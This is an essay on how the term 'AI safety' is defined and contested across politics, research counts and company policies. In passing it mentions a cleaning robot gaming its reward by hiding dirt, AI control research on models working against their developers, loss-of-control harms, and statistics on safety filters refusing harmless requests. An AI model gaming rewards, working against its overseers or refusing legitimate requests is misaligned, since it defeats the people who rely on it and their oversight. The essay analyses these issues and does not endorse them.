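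Existential risk is also an odd case of horizontal creep. Death is already the first harm on any engineer's list, so extinction differs largely in the number of deaths. A future in which everyone survives but has lost control over how the world is run does go beyond that list. Fearnley and Habli mention this loss of human agency, and it is a better example of their point than extinction. The case for vertical creep is stronger, because mild distress falls outside the engineers' baseline and was not what the people worried about catastrophe had in mind either.

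### The argument over a wider word

Some of the people who widened the label did so openly and deliberately. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson published "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" in *Science* in July 2023. Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes it as a case against a narrow technical approach. They argued that the danger of an AI system depends on the companies, markets and governments around it, so better engineering of the model cannot be enough. They wrote that powerful people had used unchecked digital technology at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and that "making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too." That November, Lazar helped run a workshop at Stanford that brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability, according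 to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

The wider meaning became American policy the same month. On 1 November 2023, as the UK opened its summit, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London. A White House briefing listed "Defining AI Safety" among the speech's goals (American Presidency Project, 2023). In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) began with cyberattacks and biological weapons, then asked whether it is not "existential for him" when a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan. She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a father in prison because of biased facial recognition. Harris concluded that AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". Her argument depends on shifting the meaning of "existential"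 from what could end humanity to what could ruin one person's life. The examples are still serious harms, and any engineer would count losing medical cover as a danger to health.

The summit's declaration went further. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, said in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023) that it stretched safety to include human rights and the UN's development goals, "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli cite this remark as resistance to the widening, but Tasioulas also hoped the stretching was an admission that the existential-risk framing had been too restrictive. On the same page, Brent Mittelstadt, also at Oxford, complained that the summit had defined safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risk, cybersecurity and terrorism. He was discussing the subjects governments had chosen to focus on, rather than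 the declaration they signed.

An article in The Conversation made Tasioulas's argument at greater length and suggested that "safety" had come to cover so much because it gave rival factions in government, industry and civil society a politically neutral term they could all support. It also criticized the declaration for listing privacy separately from human rights and fairness separately from ethics, as if privacy were not a human right and fairness were not part of ethics, and for not ranking its values by priority.

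Some people who cared most about present harms also distrusted the term "AI safety". Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, recalled how the Truman administration tried to protect Black Americans from mobs by promising a right to safety from "lawless violence". Chen cites the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who argues that this made "lawful" state violence more legitimate, and that reform turned into the modernisation of police bureaucracy. Chen feared that AI campaigners would similarly win audits and reporting rules while companies went on collecting data and weakening workers. The analogy is loose, since an audit can uncover a discriminatory system that a campaigner would otherwise never hear of. But a safety assessment usually starts from the assumption that a system will exist, which is a real problem for those who want to ask whether it should exist at all.

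Opposition from the other direction intensified in March 2024, when a committee that advises the White House on AI held a panel on what the term should include. One attendee told Albergotti of a worry that the broad definition grouped political subjects such as content moderation with non-political ones such as biological weapons, so conservatives would come to hear "AI safety" as "woke AI". Google's Gemini had recently drawn America's founding fathers as Black, and critics of content moderation were already blaming safety work for such results.

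Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction, wanted separate names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and for making banks' AI systems lend fairly. He also guessed, without offering evidence, that bias researchers were broadening the term to thwart the work on extinction. Albergotti compared the broad view to asking the US workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions too. The comparison is a good argument for dividing the work among several agencies but a weaker one for narrowing the term, since a government can give related jobs to different offices and still use one heading for them. According to Data & Society, the committee took the broad view and advised the US AI Safety Institute to treat safety as "an expansive field".

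### Whether the word became partisan

Part of the worry came true within a year. In early 2025 the US standards agency NIST issued new guidance to scientists working with the institute. The guidance dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias", according to *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025). In July President Trump signed an order against "woke" AI in government contracts, and the administration's AI plan told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, according to Brookings. Like Harris, the order used "existential" in a new way, calling diversity programmes and related ideas "an existential threat to reliable AI" (quoted in WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*). Britain had already renamed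 its institute and given up work on bias and disinformation (Fortune, 2025), and in 2026 a NIST consortium also dropped "safety" from its name (The National, 2026).

Researchers who study concept creep call this kind of narrowing contraction. The broad definition may not have caused the damage, because the new administration wanted less regulation of AI in general and would probably have cut the work on bias under any name. NIST also deleted "AI fairness", which was already a separate term from "AI safety".

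By the autumn of 2026 the main partisan fight was over whether to slow AI development and regulate it. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that warnings from the leading laboratories set off the dispute. Trump dismissed the warnings as the work of "negative forces", and some allies saw them as a ploy by dominant companies to obtain favourable rules. These attacks concerned catastrophic risks, the part of AI safety that was supposed to stay out of politics once the subject no longer included content moderation. The parties did not divide cleanly. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a slowdown, and Republican senator Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk".

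Voters are less divided over AI than Washington is. An Annenberg survey found that two in three Americans thought the government had done too little about AI, with almost no difference between the parties, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also calls partisan differences "negligible", though the institute campaigns for regulation. Partisan differences appear when the question mentions a rival. In a Politico poll that Goddard quotes in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split over whether to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead over China. All these polls covered risk and regulation, so they don't show what people take "AI safety" to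 mean.

The midterm elections of November 2026 did not settle the matter. A safety network funded largely by Anthropic backed candidates of both parties. The Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost, but *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) notes that Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year, which makes the effect of AI money hard to isolate. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that fears of partisanship are overdone, because a popular cause makes the politicians who adopt it look better and is not harmed by their support.

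On the American right, "safety" has meanings other than "woke AI." According to an earlier edition of Gage's guide, Trump's populist supporters take it to mean protecting children, while the investors and executives of the "Tech Right" take it to mean big companies using regulation to shut out competitors.

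## How researchers define and count their own field

Researchers disagree about the scope of AI safety as much as politicians do. Where they draw the boundary affects which papers a conference accepts, which projects win grants and which experts governments consult. It also affects every count of safety papers or researchers, because whoever is counting must first decide which ones qualify.

### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

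Concern about AI safety predates the term. In a 1960 essay quoted by Tech Policy Press, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the modern field to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could turn out extremely well or catastrophically, so research on controlling it had to come first. No such machine existed, and the early work was largely philosophical.

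A 2016 paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", turned these worries into five technical problems, which a cleaning robot can illustrate. The robot may knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (negative side effects). If its score depends on how little dirt it sees, it may hide the dirt instead of removing it (reward hacking). Its owner can't check every decision it makes (scalable oversight). It may try a wet mop on an electrical socket to find out what happens (unsafe exploration). A robot that learned its job in an office may behave badly in a factory (distributional shift).

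"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was about accidents, which it defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design. This definition classifies harms by cause, regardless of size. It would cover a self-driving car that crashes, a loan program that turns out to be biased and a superintelligence that escapes control. It would not cover a terrorist's use of a chatbot or a surveillance system that works as its buyer intended.

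David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who has long worked on extinction risk, thinks the term's breadth was partly tactical. Krueger recalls in the 2026 post *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern more respectable by grouping it with problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This is one participant's memory, and the motive is hard to check. Some researchers may simply have wanted problems they could run experiments on.

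The tactic worked well enough that researchers with no interest in extinction began to call themselves AI safety researchers, and those who did care about it needed a more specific term. Some chose "existential safety" and others chose "alignment". Krueger noted in a 2021 doctoral thesis that "alignment" had become the more popular term for technical work on existential risk.

The meaning of "alignment" then widened too. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger's second post, traces the change to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate "apple" into French if a user gave it a list of fruits and their translations with the last translation left blank, but it did not reliably follow plain instructions, because it had learned only to predict text. Developers used alignment techniques to make such models follow instructions, and many researchers began to use "alignment"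 for any work on getting a language model to do what people want. One of them recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger remarks that the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

"AI safety" is again common shorthand for work on extinction risk, though it still covers much else. The older terms "short-term" and "long-term" safety were no clearer. Krueger objects that "long-term" assumes the danger is far away. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas agree in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024), and add that "short-term" is equally misleading for bias and inequality, which will persist for the foreseeable future.

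### Three conceptions of the field

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should choose a definition on its merits, and they compare three. Under the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. Under the Engineering Conception, a project belongs to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI.

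The choice changes which projects count:

| Project | Safety | Catastrophic | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing racial bias in hiring software | Yes | No | If it uses engineering methods |
| Detecting unusual inputs to today's models | Yes | Only if linked to future catastrophe | Yes |
| A philosophical argument that capable AI agents would seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Licences for very large training runs | Yes | Yes | No |

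Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that most safety researchers would accept the first definition if asked, but that they often behave as if they held the second or third. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger to describe this. A group's manifest concept is the one its members believe they are applying, and its operative concept is the one that determines how they use the word. For example, a café owner may sincerely say that a "regular" is anyone who comes in every week, but give the regulars' discount only to friends. The owner's manifest concept of a regular is then a weekly customer, and the operative concept is a friend.

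As evidence they cite Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences but adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risk. They also cite an influential 2021 paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, which defined safety research as making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, emphasizing "long-term and long-tail risks". A 2022 guide to the field used "AI safety" interchangeably with "AGI safety", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI about as capable as people across most tasks.

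Most of this evidence consists of definitions and mission statements, which show what people think "safety" means. Records of how they apply the word would be more informative. For researchers, the closest thing to such a record is a list of what they publish and with whom.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini set two tests for a good definition of AI safety. It should explain why the field's typical research programmes belong together, and it should help reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

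On the first test, they point out that software for detecting unusual inputs has little in common with a philosopher's argument about whether intelligent agents would seek power. Under the Safety Conception, both belong to the field because both aim to prevent harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception would exclude much ordinary safety work, since most technical researchers experiment on existing models with methods that apply equally to small and large harms. It would also hide connections between those harms. A language model, for example, produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text.

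The Engineering Conception would exclude the power-seeking argument less clearly than Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest. A safety engineer's first job is to identify hazards, and an argument that a future machine would seek power could count as identifying one. They themselves classify some research on badly specified goals as hazard identification.

For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first funds the projects it expects to reduce harm the most, and governments consult its members according to how much they know about reducing harm. The other two work the same way, except that one considers only future catastrophes and the other only engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first community to do best, because each restriction rules out some useful projects and experts in advance.

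They also object that the Catastrophic Conception leads to gatekeeping. Two teams could run the same experiment on a current model, but only the team that claimed relevance to future systems would count as doing AI safety. In practice, the researchers who make that claim are the ones who already accept this conception.

### Whether preventing harm is too broad an aim

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a definition broad enough to cover loan decisions, hate speech and extinction still excludes plenty of ethical research on AI, because that research isn't about harm. Some researchers ask who has the right to exercise power through AI, or what justice requires for people an AI system has already injured. Others value transparency for its own sake, or want to use AI to improve political representation.

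The reply shows that the definition has a blurry boundary. The paper's introduction places research on the private concentration of power inside AI safety, while a later section says that questions about power are not naturally questions of harm reduction. Presumably the definition covers a paper on the damage done by a monopoly but not one on whether the monopoly is legitimate, though many papers discuss both. The definition also depends on a project's aim, so it allows a milder form of the gatekeeping that the paper criticizes. If two teams make the same image classifier more reliable, one to prevent accidents and the other to improve accuracy, only the first is doing AI safety by this definition.

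Defining AI safety as preventing harm from AI also leaves "harm" undefined. Under Guide 51, an unaffordable electricity bill is not a harm caused by a heater, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini count economic harm. People who accept the definition can therefore still disagree about nearly every case they disagreed about before.

A field may also need a narrower aim to set priorities. If AI could kill everyone, a community that spreads its money over every harm may neglect the worst one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that a broad field can still put work on catastrophic risk first, but only if it merits priority, and they suspect it would not.

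Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a community that already knows how much harm each project would prevent, which makes this answer too easy. Real funders have no common scale for comparing a fairer hiring program with a slightly lower chance of extinction. They also note that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that already exist. A broad field could shift toward work on present harms for that reason alone.

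Work on catastrophe can be protected by giving it its own budget within the broad field, much as a government can give related jobs to separate offices. The case for a broad definition is therefore a good reply to the claim that research on bias isn't "really" safety. It gives weaker support to a practical recommendation that Harding and Kirk-Giannini draw from it, that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

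### Counting papers

To count papers, researchers have to turn a definition into a rule that a person or program can apply thousands of times. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) wanted to test the common association of AI safety with existential risk. They searched two large academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus, finishing on 1 November 2023. A paper had to include a term for AI or machine learning and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". It also needed a word linked to some stage of a system's life, but almost any AI paper would meet that condition because the accepted words included "model", "data" and "system".

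Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search produced 2,666 papers, and they added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then discarded papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow domain. That left 383 of the 2,783.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as a mislabelled photograph in the training data or a blurred image from a camera. A lack of monitoring was second, and systems built to the wrong specification were third. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers directly about existential risk. The two researchers concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on making technology safe.

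Their choice of search terms partly explains the result. In statistics and machine learning, "robust" is the standard word for a method that tolerates noise and outliers, so a search for it will find many papers on such methods. The requirement for a safety motive removed some of these, but it could not add papers that the search had missed, and the search terms did not include "existential", "catastrophic", "fair" or "bias". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the databases also leave out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Their review shows that a large body of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but it can't show what share of the field that research makes up.

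*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post, used a much narrower definition. A language model sorted all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences into four classes, based on their titles and abstracts. The "AI safety" class covered the most advanced models and misalignment. The other three were reliability, fairness and general capabilities. Much of the work on noise and outliers, the biggest category for Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, would therefore not have counted as safety.

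The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The largest group, with 657 papers, concerned interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The yearly number rose from 101 in 2023 to 999 in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come. Most of the 2,328 papers therefore appeared after Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search.

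Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) chose a deliberately broad definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as work that helps AI systems do their intended jobs in real-world conditions "with minimal adverse side effects". This covers bias, robustness and explainability as well as alignment. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023.

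ETO searched the English-language research literature on AI, while the 2026 post covered only three conferences, so their definitions explain only part of the gap between 45,000 and 2,328. The two counts also give different pictures of who does safety research. In the 2026 post, OpenAI's researchers appear on 74 papers and Anthropic's on 51. ETO's Research Almanac, which covers 2019 to 2024, lists neither among its ten most prolific companies. Those ten include IBM, with 241 articles, and the German car-parts maker Bosch, with 93.

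Even ETO's broad definition has exclusions that would surprise people in the field. It normally leaves out research agendas, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" might not count as AI safety research. It also leaves out indirect effects, such as AI eventually destabilising governments, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include.

### Two lists of keywords

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used one set of search terms and found one broad field, while Roytburg and Miller used two sets and found two fields. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and took 114 keywords for AI safety and 102 for AI ethics from surveys of each subject. The safety list included "reward hacking", "jailbreaking" and "existential risk", and the ethics list included "algorithmic bias", "surveillance technology" and "hate speech".

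Keywords alone matched too many irrelevant papers. When Roytburg and Miller tested the safety list on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, it matched 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of the others. They therefore had a language model check every match and discard papers whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics, which reduced the set from 11,831 papers to 6,442.

They then scored each remaining paper by dividing its safety keyword matches by its total keyword matches. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything between was mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones.

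The near-equal totals and the small middle group depend on the keyword lists. "Hate speech" is an ethics keyword, and "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, is a safety keyword. A paper on why chatbots produce abuse could be counted under either subject, depending on its vocabulary, although Harding and Kirk-Giannini use that example to show that the two subjects are continuous. The choice of conferences also affects the results, because two of the 12 specialise in ethics and society, and they supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers.

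Roytburg and Miller's main finding concerns who works with whom. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, they report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. For collaborations involving a safety researcher the figure was 73.5%, and for those involving an ethics researcher it was 68.2%. The total is higher than both because a collaboration across the divide lowers each group's figure but counts only once overall. For every such collaboration, the two group figures imply

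0.735 ÷ 0.265 = 2.77 within safety, and 0.682 ÷ 0.318 = 2.14 within ethics,

which gives 4.91 ÷ 5.91, or 83.1%.

This sum includes only two groups, yet 51% of the authors in the network were mixed. Roytburg and Miller can't have left all of them out. When someone who has published only on safety writes a paper with someone who has published only on ethics, the paper goes on both records, and at least one of the two becomes mixed. Leaving out mixed authors would therefore remove every collaboration across the divide, and the figure would be 100%. Roytburg and Miller must have put at least some mixed authors on one side or the other, but the paper's methods section gives no rule for this, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

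Some separation between safety and ethics researchers is probably real. Roytburg and Miller found significantly more collaboration within groups in the real data than when they shuffled the labels at random. But the divide looks smaller when they count the pairs of researchers connected by a chain of up to five collaborations. Such chains connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were slightly more likely to be connected to safety researchers than to one another.

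They also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two. The figure was still 52.9% when the field labels were shuffled, so most of that dependence comes from how scientists collaborate in general, with a few prolific authors connecting everybody else.

These results are still better evidence of what the field means by safety in practice than mission statements are, because they are based on what researchers did. They support Harding and Kirk-Giannini's claim that safety and ethics researchers tend to work apart. The safety list also included ordinary terms such as "testing" and "validation", so the results don't show that safety researchers care only about catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues argue that two camps are too few, because the stereotypes of each overlap and leave out many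 people who agree with parts of both.

### Who belongs to the field

Counts of people vary at least as much as counts of papers. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the number of staff at each from its website.

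Roytburg and Miller's data contain 9,634 authors who published only on safety, about 16 times McAleese's technical total. Part of the gap arises because their count covers six years and most of these authors wrote a single paper. Only 1,233 wrote at least two. The totals also differ because McAleese counted people whose employer works on AI safety, while Roytburg and Miller counted anyone who wrote about it.

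The boundary between safety and ethics also differed between counts. McAleese included 40 people at the Centre for the Governance of AI and 15 at the AI Now Institute, which mostly studies the present social effects of AI. "AI governance" is on Roytburg and Miller's ethics list, so the same researcher could fall under safety in one count and ethics in the other.

Readers of McAleese's post argued that some of its counts were too high and others too low. McAleese listed 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a reader who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned risks from very advanced AI, which would make about six. Another reader, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, put its technical staff at 18, compared with McAleese's 10, and added that many academics work on safety without using the label or belonging to a safety organisation.

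In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) asked how the people who use the label "AI safety" became a group. They describe an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. This community grew from the early 2000s out of overlapping circles interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk.

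Ahmed and colleagues examined four places where the AI safety community recruits members and develops its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe a typical member as a computer science student who joins a reading group on *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models in order to make them safer. Funding sped up the community's growth, including grants that Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund gave to many of its organisations in 2022. The fund collapsed that year along with his cryptocurrency exchange, but the community continued. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that its members, by then spread across companies, universities and policy organisations, had gained a lasting influence on the public debate about AI.

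This method suits a study of how a community holds together, but it can't show that the community is the whole field. Committed members gather in forums and prize competitions, so a researcher who starts there will find shared beliefs, much as a search for "robust" finds papers on noise. The study also deliberately leaves out the AI ethics community. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite the study as one of several examples of treating concern about existential risk as the defining feature of AI safety, a habit they want to change.

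The 2026 conference count also suggests that the community has become a smaller part of the field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The 2026 post treats these as minimum figures because its list of organisations was incomplete and its search missed some affiliations, but these omissions can't explain such a large fall.

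Ahmed and colleagues were concerned that a minority of authors could still have most of the influence. Of the safety papers, 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, and only 10 acknowledge the next most acknowledged philanthropic funder. Conference papers also understate the community's output, because researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes. One of their main research programmes is AI control, which tries to limit the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developers. McAleese lists ten people working on AI control at Redwood Research alone, but only nine of the 2,328 conference papers are about it.

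## How companies define and test safety

Companies that sell AI use the word "safety" for several kinds of work. OpenAI's newsroom sorts announcements under headings such as "Product", "Security" and "Safety". In autumn 2026, the "Safety" heading covered both Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, and new protections for teenagers.

Most of a large AI company's safety promises fall into three groups, each concerning different harms and different victims. A catastrophic-risk policy deals with models that could help cause a disaster. Behaviour rules set out what a model may say or do for its users. Business assurances cover how the company will protect corporate customers' data and reputation.

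### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a catastrophic-risk policy, in May 2026. At the time, the company described it as an account of how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU, and said that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

The policy covers four kinds of harm: large cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation such as election interference, and loss of control over a model. Loss of control includes anything a model does on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

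OpenAI counts a risk as severe if, for example, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If a chatbot gave 60 people the same bad medical advice and they died at home over a year, no single incident would come near 50 deaths. Because the figure is only an example, OpenAI could still treat those deaths as severe, but it would not have to.

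OpenAI uses tiers of capability to judge how close a model is to causing such harm. A model enters the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons when it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. The fixed date is a sensible precaution because, if OpenAI compared each model with the previous one, small improvements could add up to a great deal of help without any single model seeming dangerous.

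OpenAI now says it estimates the probability as well as the severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, which partly addresses Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about thresholds. But its framework doesn't specify what probability of 50 deaths the company would accept, and the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold is based on "a holistic judgment".

Anthropic (2026) calls its catastrophic-risk policy a "voluntary framework". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version set capability levels and the protections each required, and Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put those protections in place in time. The company rewrote the policy substantially in February 2026. In the edition in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the notes on those levels are in an appendix, and much of the main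 text covers risk reports and how outsiders review them. Safeguards also cost money, so a company under pressure to cut costs has a reason to weaken such rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

Companies also move harms between policies. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its catastrophic-risk policy (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). It said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (its published account of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

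Thirteen months later, OpenAI's new framework included harmful manipulation as one of its four categories. The law is the most likely reason, since OpenAI wrote the framework to satisfy regulators. The restored category has no tiers, and OpenAI still thinks monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing beforehand. OpenAI can therefore treat an AI-written election campaign with fake voters as a systemic risk under one policy and a breach of its usage rules under another.

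### One request, from policy to refusal

Behaviour rules deal with harm in individual conversations, whether to the user or to somebody the user wants to hurt. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy is an example. De, Lima and Zou (2026) point out in *What is Safety?* that such policies make users partly responsible for safety. The rules mostly permit or forbid things, so the level of tolerable risk depends on how the company enforces them.

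Suppose a user asks a chatbot for 300 messages attacking a mayoral candidate, each written as if by a different resident. The company's policy restricts political campaigning, but someone at the company has to decide which requests count as campaigning, since the chatbot should presumably still tell a voter where the candidates stand on parking.

The company then needs a hazard category that a program can recognise. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and found the same word used for different problems. "Privacy", for instance, could refer to a model leaking its training data or a government spying on its citizens. In the repository's own taxonomy, the 300 messages fit both "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale" and "false or misleading information". A filter trained only on false statements would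 miss the messages if every criticism of the candidate were true and only the residents were invented.

Next, a classifier, often a smaller AI model, estimates how likely the request is to belong to the category. If the estimate is 0.83 and the company has set the cut-off at 0.7, the system blocks the request and the user sees a refusal. The chatbot may also refuse on its own because its developers trained it to. Another classifier may check the answer before the user sees it.

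The filter can block legitimate requests and allow harmful ones. A teacher who wants three fake messages for a lesson on propaganda may get a refusal. A campaign worker who asks for friendly letters about potholes one at a time may get all 300, because each letter is harmless by itself. De and colleagues describe Clio, a system Anthropic built to look for this sort of coordinated misuse across many conversations.

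Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured both kinds of error in a similar task. They asked 2024 and 2025 models to label 571 records of AI agents' actions, from the R-Judge benchmark, as safe or unsafe. For each model they report the share of harmless records it labelled correctly, and the average of that share and the share of unsafe records it caught. The share of unsafe records it missed can be calculated from these two figures. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, scored 0.97 on harmless records and 0.76 on average, so it caught 2 × 0.76 − 0.97 = 0.55 of the unsafe ones.

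| Model | Harmless records flagged | Unsafe records missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | about 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14% | 16% |
| o3-mini | 3% | 45% |

The figures show how much two systems doing the same job can differ in their mistakes. They are not the error rates of any company's live filter, because these models were judging stored records.

The number of each kind of mistake also depends on how common harmful requests are. About half the R-Judge records are unsafe, but most people who use a chatbot want nothing dangerous. If 100 of 100,000 requests were harmful, a filter with o3-mini's error rates would stop 55 of them and let 45 through. It would also refuse 2,997 harmless requests, about 98% of all its refusals. The company could raise the cut-off to refuse fewer harmless requests, but more harmful ones would then get through.

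A filter that checks only the text also cannot take into account who receives an answer. Kempermann and colleagues found that advice that was safe for most people could be unsafe for a vulnerable client.

### What a business customer buys

A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model worries first that confidential information will be exposed or reused, harming the bank and its clients. OpenAI tells such customers that "we don't train our models on your organization's data by default", on a page that De and colleagues quote. "By default" describes a setting, so the customer should check who can change it.

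OpenAI also says that its security programme is "aligned with" four international standards on information security and privacy, which is a weaker claim than being certified to them. It says that SOC 2 Type II evaluations support the programme. In these evaluations, an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. The evaluations are useful evidence, and closer to ordinary engineering practice than much of the catastrophic-risk policy, but they concern procedures, and a customer can't learn from them how often data will leak.

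The bank also wants to protect its reputation. If its chatbot swears at a customer or recommends a rival's mortgage, nobody has suffered harm in the sense of Guide 51, yet preventing this may be the main reason the bank wants a filter. A poison-control service may need the opposite setting, because it has to discuss overdoses frankly and the bank would rather its chatbot never did. If the service used a filter that is "safe" for the bank, the filter could block advice about an overdose and a patient could die.

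Assurances to business customers can also conflict with behaviour rules. A company has to examine many conversations together to catch the campaign worker with the 300 letters, but its corporate customers want as few people as possible to see their conversations. Anthropic describes Clio's analysis as "privacy-preserving", which suggests the company recognised this conflict.

### Who answers for the harm

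Companies describe at length what they will try to prevent. De and colleagues studied how companies present safety in public, including who is supposed to answer for harm that still occurs. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation) and took the top 25 results for each company. By July 2025 they had 75 documents, made up of 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages. They read these using critical discourse analysis, a method of studying how language gives some people authority and makes certain arrangements seem normal.

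De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility widely. OpenAI wanted policymakers and AI developers to govern the technology together. Google asked governments and civil society for guidance, and warned that users might trust a system more than it deserved. The companies were much vaguer about accountability, which De and colleagues define as the obligation to explain and justify harm that has occurred. They could not tell from the documents who would face consequences for such harm. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law.

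De and colleagues also argue that companies give themselves room to fail by stressing how unpredictable AI is. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and its *How we think about safety and alignment* treats safety as a science that the company learns partly by releasing its products. The criticism is a little unfair, because the quoted statement is true. Drug companies also discover rare side effects only after a medicine goes on sale. But a drug company has duties once it discovers them, and the documents were weakest on what an AI company owes people after it discovers a harm.

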